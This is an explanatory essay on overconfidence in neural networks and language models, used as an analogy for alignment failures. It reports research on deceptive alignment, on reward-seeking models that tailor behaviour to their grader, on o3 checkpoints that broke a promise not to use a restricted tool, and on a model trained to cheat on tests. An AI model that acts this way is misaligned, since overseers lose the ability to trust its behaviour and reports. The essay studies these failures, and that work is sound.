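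In their own experiments it sharpened. They trained the language model GLM-4.5-Air to search old news articles and forecast events from a prediction market. With a logarithmic reward, the squared error summed over outcomes was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The model's error before this training was 0.731, so training with the division made its forecasts worse. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. With a squared-error reward, the figures were 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it, but about half of that difference came from 121 unusable outputs, which received the worst possible score. The division made no significant difference to accuracy with either reward.

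The division in GRPO matters most when the reward is a proper scoring rule. With a right-or-wrong reward, removing the division would not restore calibration, because that reward favours certainty either way.

### Frontier models in 2026

Companies rarely disclose enough about post-training to show which of these causes affects their models, but outside tests show that the results vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports the following figures, among others.

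| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 |

A human tester had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than any of the models. Claude Opus 4.6 had about half the ECE of Claude Opus 4.5 with nearly the same accuracy, so greater accuracy can't explain most of the improvement. The developer may have changed the training to improve calibration, but the figures alone can't confirm this.

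Good calibration on one test does not guarantee it on another, even for newer models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions that required them to find evidence. GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in almost every answer. On the easier version of the test, these answers averaged 98.5% confidence but were correct only 82.9% of the time. That gap of nearly 16 points is about the same as WideResNet 32's on CIFAR-100. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence covered a wider range.

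Stated confidence can still be informative near the limit of a model's abilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated as having at least a 50% chance of being within its reach, and state a probability for each. They excluded 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. When a conjecture it resolved was paired with one it did not, the resolved one had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time. This is far from perfect, but better than chance, even among conjectures the model had already selected as promising.

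## What miscalibration shows about gaps between objective and behaviour

An image classifier that has memorised its labels and a language model rewarded only for correct answers can be equally overconfident for different reasons. The classifier's loss favours true probabilities, but its training sample contains too few cases where the patterns it learned fail. The language model's reward itself favours certainty. The lessons we can draw from overconfidence about other gaps between objective and behaviour therefore depend on where each gap arises.

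### Five places where a gap can enter

1. The objective misstates the intent. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a case in 2016, in which an agent in a boat game pursued reward signals at the expense of other measures of success.
2. The training sample misses cases that the population contains, such as a near-copy of the blurry shirt photo with the label "T-shirt".
3. The model family is too narrow to contain the right predictor.
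4. The optimiser distorts the objective or stops short of its minimum.
5. The data change after training.

Statisticians have a formula for the three in the middle. Let $f^*$ be the predictor that outputs the true probabilities, $f_F$ the member of the family with the lowest population loss, $f_n$ the member with the lowest training loss, and $\hat f$ the predictor that training actually produces. Then

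$$R(\hat f) - R(f^*) = \underbrace{R(f_F) - R(f^*)}_{\text{model family}} + \underbrace{R(f_n) - R(f_F)}_{\text{sample}} + \underbrace{R(\hat f) - R(f_n)}_{\text{optimiser}}.$$

The formula does not cover the other two, because it assumes that $R$ is the right loss and averages over the right data.

The optimiser's term can be negative. For example, the one-weight model's labels are flipped 10% of the time, but a training sample might have only one flipped label in 20. The training loss is then lowest at a confidence of 95%, where the population loss is 0.346, compared with 0.325 at the true 90%. The sample therefore adds 0.021. If training stops when the confidence reaches 90%, the optimiser's term is −0.021 and the two cancel. A network may therefore be well calibrated only because two errors of opposite sign cancel.

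| Cause of miscalibration | Where the gap enters |
|---|---|
| Label smoothing and focal loss, whose minimum is not the true probability | Objective |
| Rewards for correct answers only, which favour certainty | Objective |
| Repeated training on single labels for ambiguous images | Sample |
| Chance correlations between label noise and irrelevant inputs | Sample |
| An S-shaped curve fitted to probabilities that form a staircase | Model family |
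| Clipped gradients in private training (DP-SGD) | Optimiser, by distortion |
| Division by the spread of rewards in GRPO | Optimiser, by distortion |
| Training that ends while confidence still lags behind accuracy | Optimiser, by stopping short |
| Cloud, blur or new kinds of object | Changed data |

Some of these placements depend on what counts as the objective. Someone who treats the rescaled reward in GRPO as the real objective would move that row to the top group. The overconfidence is the same either way, but they would describe the remedy as repairing the objective rather than the algorithm.

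It can also be hard to tell whether an agent fails because its training sample missed cases or because the data changed after training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, so the agent learned to run right. The sample missed cases if the designer wanted the agent to handle levels with coins anywhere, but if the agent was meant only for levels like those in training, it works as intended until the data change.

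Brown and Young (2026) studied this kind of failure across more than 100 training pipelines in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, then observed them in over 250 environments outside the training distribution.

### Inner alignment and internal search

Alignment researchers have their own terms for such gaps. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) considers what happens if training produces a model that is itself an optimiser, meaning a system that searches through possibilities for those that score highly on an explicit objective. Inner alignment is the problem of making the model's objective match the one used to train it. The paper's most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves perfectly during training and evaluation as a means to some other objective, which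 it pursues once deployed.

WideResNet 32 has no inner alignment problem under this definition, because it does not search for anything. Strictly, the agent that runs right has none either if it has only learned to press one button.

Matthew Barnett argued that harmful generalisation doesn't need internal search. He gave the example of a simulated lunar lander that earns a reward for setting down on a landing pad. A pad is a patch of ground between two flags, but in training every pad is also painted red. The lander could learn a short list of rules: if the red ground is to the left, set the thrusters to 45% and 50%; if it is to the right, swap the two settings; if it is directly below, set both to 35%. If this lander is above a blue pad and a red crater, it will steer competently into the crater.

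No rule in the list involves comparing outcomes or referring to an objective. Barnett points out that calling the lander mistaken about where the pad was is a figure of speech, since it located the red ground correctly. More accurate information about the scene would not help it.

A lander with three rules can't do much damage, so the argument depends on whether such a system can become more capable. Barnett suggests that the rules could call on very capable subroutines, such as ones for proving a theorem or finding the fastest route to Paris, while the top level remained a list of cases.

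Critics replied that finding a route to Paris is a search. They also doubted that a list of cases could compete with a system that searches at the top level, since evolution produced search in humans when it could have produced more reflexes. Another reply was that a list of cases is an optimiser with a piecewise objective, simple enough for interpretability tools to read. Barnett answered that one can describe anything as maximising something. For example, one can say that a pocket calculator maximises the probability of displaying whatever its program makes it display, but this adds no information beyond what is in the program.

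A further difficulty with the 2019 definition is that humans may not satisfy it. No known part of the brain stores an explicit objective for the rest to maximise, yet people plainly pursue goals other than reproductive success, which is what evolution selects for. Ant colonies are a stranger case, because thousands of ants following simple rules together carry out a kind of search for food, and the same rules sometimes lead them to follow one another in a circle until they die.

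Overconfidence supports Barnett's narrow point, because it is a systematic departure from what the population loss favours and it occurs in networks that nobody describes as searching. Researchers have also worked out a mechanism for it. It does not help settle how much a system can do without search, which is the disputed question, because an overconfident classifier causes harm only through what people or other programs do with its answers.

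### Whether this is a problem of deep learning in general

A related dispute is whether inner alignment is a distinct problem. On one view, a network that fails to do what its reward favours is an ordinary failure of deep learning. On this view, a model that isn't optimising the reward must perform worse in training than it could, and further training should reduce the difference.

A researcher who co-wrote the 2019 paper gave two answers. A deceptively aligned model performs no worse in training, because it behaves well there on purpose. And a model might learn a proxy that is simpler, faster to compute or easier to find, even if this somewhat lowers its training performance.

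Calibration offers a third answer, which is that the unwanted behaviour can score better in training, without deception or a costly proxy. For the network that had memorised its images, lowering the confidence to the correct 80% would have raised the training loss, so more training on the same images makes the overconfidence worse. The premise that a gap must show up as poor training performance is therefore false, even for very simple systems, whenever the training loss and the population loss diverge.

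The sceptics are right that this explanation is a general one about learning from finite data and does not depend on a special theory of goals.

### How far the analogy holds

Overconfidence is a useful model for worse failures for three reasons. Cross-entropy is a sound objective, so the problem isn't that the designer chose the wrong one. The errors tend to fall on one side of the right value instead of scattering around it. And we can explain the failure without attributing desires to the network.

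The differences are at least as important. Overconfidence shows up on held-out data, where 10,000 labelled test images are enough to expose a 15-point gap between confidence and accuracy. Adjusting a single parameter often corrects it. A classifier's confidence is also a fixed function of the pixels, so it is the same whether the image comes from a test set or a customer.

Højmark and colleagues studied a failure that depends on whether the model represents itself as being graded. Such a failure has none of these three convenient properties.

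### Models that learn to please their grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's outputs. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents this grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one give the same outputs, so testing them on more graded examples can't tell them apart.

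Their method changes a model's beliefs and observes the effect on its behaviour. They fine-tune one copy of the model on synthetic documents, written like news articles or academic papers, which imply that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) and another authority prefers for-loops. They fine-tune a second copy on documents that imply the reverse. The other authority can be the user, the developer's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU regulation.

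Two copies are necessary because a single one would prove little. If a model reads that graders like list comprehensions and begins to write them, the documents may simply have brought list comprehensions to the fore, or the model may have inferred that users like them too. A companion article, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), therefore measures the difference between the two copies:

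$$\text{grader gap} = q_1 - q_2.$$

Here $q_1$ is how often list comprehensions appear in code from the copy whose documents say the grader likes them, and $q_2$ is how often they appear in code from the other copy. Putting the same statements in the prompt would be easier, but a capable model might disbelieve them or realise it is being tested. One model whose prompt stated a grader preference treated the statement as a trap and chose against the preference.

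They applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. The models' tendency to follow the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose from early to late checkpoints. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap between them stayed comparatively flat, so the models had not just become more obedient to everyone.

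A second experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken, grader rewards completion | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The figures need careful interpretation. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its previous level, probably because all the documents discussed honesty at length. The strength of the coding trend also varied between evaluations.

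The measure seems to work. With gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, the gap on list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points after another group trained the model to cheat on tests. It rose much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

It is uncertain how general the effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning on checkable answers will produce reward-seeking.

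More data reduces a classifier's overconfidence. In Bai and colleagues' theorem, doubling the sample roughly halves it. Højmark and colleagues give a reason to expect more data to help less when a grader's verdicts determine the reward. The grader also judges each new training case, so a model that predicts the verdicts correctly earns full reward on the new cases too. Training then doesn't penalise the model, and may only teach it more about what graders reward.

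The contrast is less sharp for the confidence that language models state in words, because reinforcement learning can shape a stated percentage like any other output. If training rewards accurate confidence with a proper scoring rule, a model that reports its uncertainty faithfully and a model that reports whatever the grader scores highly will agree on every graded question. The forecaster who adjusts the announced probability to please the scorer was a poor description of an image classifier, but may be a fair one of a reward-seeking language model. The contrastive method could test this by telling one copy of the model that graders reward bold answers and another that they reward admissions of doubt.

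### Which traits spread in reinforcement learning

A trait can become common in training although nothing in the reward mentions it. Suppose half of a model's responses sound certain and 60% of those are correct, while the other half sound hesitant and 40% of those are correct. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. An idealised update multiplies the probability of each response by its reward and rescales. The share of certain-sounding responses goes from 50% to

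$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 60\%,$$

and after another update to 69%. The tone did nothing to make the answers correct. It spread because it kept company with correctness.

The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes this in general. If each response keeps its trait level $s$ and has reward $r$, one such update changes the average trait level by

$$\Delta \bar s = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r, s)}{\bar r}.$$

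In the example, the covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, and their ratio gives the rise of 0.10. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the prediction with GRPO on a policy that stores a probability for each of 16 actions on each of 512 prompts. The reward depended on a hidden quality of the action, and the experimenters built traits that correlated with that quality but were not part of the reward. The reward function stayed the same throughout, yet positively correlated traits became more common and negatively correlated ones became rarer.

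Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents trait selection decomposition, a framework that quantifies the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research verified it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models.

Variety in training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favours reward-seeking, and hypothesises that more varied training makes it more likely. In the model, the less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to become dominant. The boundary where this happens is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes.

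A rough calculation shows where such a line could come from. In basic policy-gradient training, a rare strategy with probability $p$ grows at a rate proportional to $p^2$, because the model has to try the strategy to be rewarded for it and because a rare strategy's share responds weakly to each update. It therefore takes off after a time of about $1/p$. Let a specialised trick start at probability $h$ in each of $n$ environments, and a general strategy at probability $g$ in all of them. Each trick gets only a fraction $1/n$ of the training and takes off after about $n/h$, while the general strategy takes off after about $1/g$. The general strategy wins the race when

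$$n > \frac{h}{g}.$$

With $h$ at one in a hundred and $g$ at one in ten thousand, it takes more than 100 environments.

If the toy model is a good guide, variety in training reduces overconfidence but encourages reward-seeking. Carrell and colleagues' network stayed calibrated when trained on fresh images, because memorising particular images no longer helped. Fresh environments also make particular tricks less useful, but a model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards can use that skill in every environment. That would be a strong reason not to apply the remedies for overconfidence to reward-seeking.

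### Systematic and incoherent error

Both failures so far are systematic. Many errors of AI systems may not be, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tried to measure the proportions. They ran the same model on the same task many times and split its error in the classical way:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

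On a multiple-choice question, a model that always picks the same wrong option has an incoherence of 0. The table gives some other cases, all with option A correct. They use squared error, with each answer coded as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest.

| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B 90%, A 10% | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
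| A, B, C and D equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

In the last row, the model gives the same wrong answer every time it errs, but the incoherence is high because the model is usually right. The ratio therefore depends on accuracy as well as on the kind of mistakes the model makes.

Hägele and colleagues tested four reasoning models or families from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3) on two multiple-choice benchmarks (GPQA and MMLU), the programming benchmark SWE-Bench, and a set of safety questions. On all of these tasks, errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. The effect was largest when a model happened to reason for longer than it usually did on the same problem. Setting a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence only modestly.

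Larger models' errors were more coherent than smaller models' on easy tasks, but equally or less coherent on hard ones.

Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers of various sizes to imitate an optimiser by predicting each step of steepest descent on a quadratic function. Bias fell much faster with size than variance did, meaning that larger models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They add that rewards that train in the wrong goal remain a problem, and a relatively more important one. Their method needs a well-defined right answer, so it provides little evidence about open-ended or hidden goals.

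Overconfidence doesn't fit neatly into the division of error into bias and variance. Suppose the true probability of label 1 is ½ for some input, and label noise pushes a network's logit to +2 or −2 with equal probability, depending on the training sample. The predicted probability averaged over training samples is ½, so the prediction has no bias. But each network is 88% confident in an answer that is right half the time, whichever label it favours. Averaging the probabilities of many such networks would remove this overconfidence, which is one reason deep ensembles are well calibrated. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several samples from a model also made its errors less incoherent, though an agent can't combine several attempts at an action that can't be undone.

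Random errors in a model's answers can produce a systematic gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Even if its mistakes are mostly incoherent, its confidence in them may still be consistently too high.

### The objection that this is only overfitting

Someone trained in statistics may call all of this overfitting, meaning that a network does better on its training set than on new data. Textbooks already explain why this happens, so describing it in terms of objectives and behaviour may seem needlessly grand to them.

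For WideResNet 32 the objection is mostly right, since the best-supported cause of its overconfidence is a sample that misses cases.

But overfitting doesn't explain every case in the table. Logistic regression on the staircase of probabilities is overconfident even with unlimited data. Bereket and Leskovec's minimal model had nothing to memorise, and GRPO still drove its predictions to the extremes. Adding more questions would not fix this, because a reward for correct answers would still favour certainty.

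The word "overfitting" also doesn't explain why networks become overconfident rather than underconfident. When Bai and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with one that bends the other way, fitting noise produced underconfidence in a narrow range. A developer who watches only the error rate would not notice the problem, because test error can keep falling while test loss rises.

The objection is more useful for sorting other cases. Ordinary overfitting shows up on held-out data from the training distribution. The agent that runs right would pass that test perfectly, because the coin is also at the right-hand end of the held-out levels. A reward-seeking model would pass too, and would still pass if the developer moved the coins, as long as a grader scored the result. Overconfidence is the easy case, and developers' ability to measure and correct it is little evidence that they could do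 the same for failures that held-out data cannot reveal.

### Whether overconfidence in capable systems is a safety problem

Alignment researchers disagree about whether overconfidence matters in its own right. Some think it does, because a system can do great harm without bad intentions. An AI helping to design its successor or a new institution might wrongly judge the plan safe and persuade its developers to go ahead. These researchers also think overconfidence arises more naturally from training than scheming does, since current models are already overconfident.

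Their opponents think the worry is misplaced. They argue that a system able to threaten the world would first have to learn from many mistakes, and that general overconfidence is among the easiest to notice. It is also easy to correct, since the system only has to lower its initial confidence estimates. An overconfident system would also tend to fail at its own plans, which might give people a warning. Finally, they argue that many errors people attribute to overconfidence are ordinary mistakes.

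However, easy fixes don't always happen. The most successful people aren't the best calibrated, and companies have released models with faults that looked easier to fix than miscalibration. Feedback may also be missing in the fields where a mistake would be worst.

Suppose, for example, that a system reviews 20 plans and is 99% confident that each is safe. If it is calibrated and the plans are independent, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 18%. If only 90% of such plans are safe, the chance is 88%. Checking 50 past plans with known outcomes would reveal the difference, because about five would have failed, while the system's confidence implied one at most. Fitting a temperature to those outcomes could then correct the overconfidence.

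So the optimists are right about tasks with plentiful and prompt feedback, but calibration research offers less support for their view elsewhere. A temperature fitted on familiar kinds of object did not close the gap that Su and colleagues found on new ones. Lowering every estimate also works poorly when a model is overconfident in one region and underconfident in another, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found in language models. There are not fifty precedents for deploying a new kind of AI system, and if the deployment goes badly there may be no chance to collect them.
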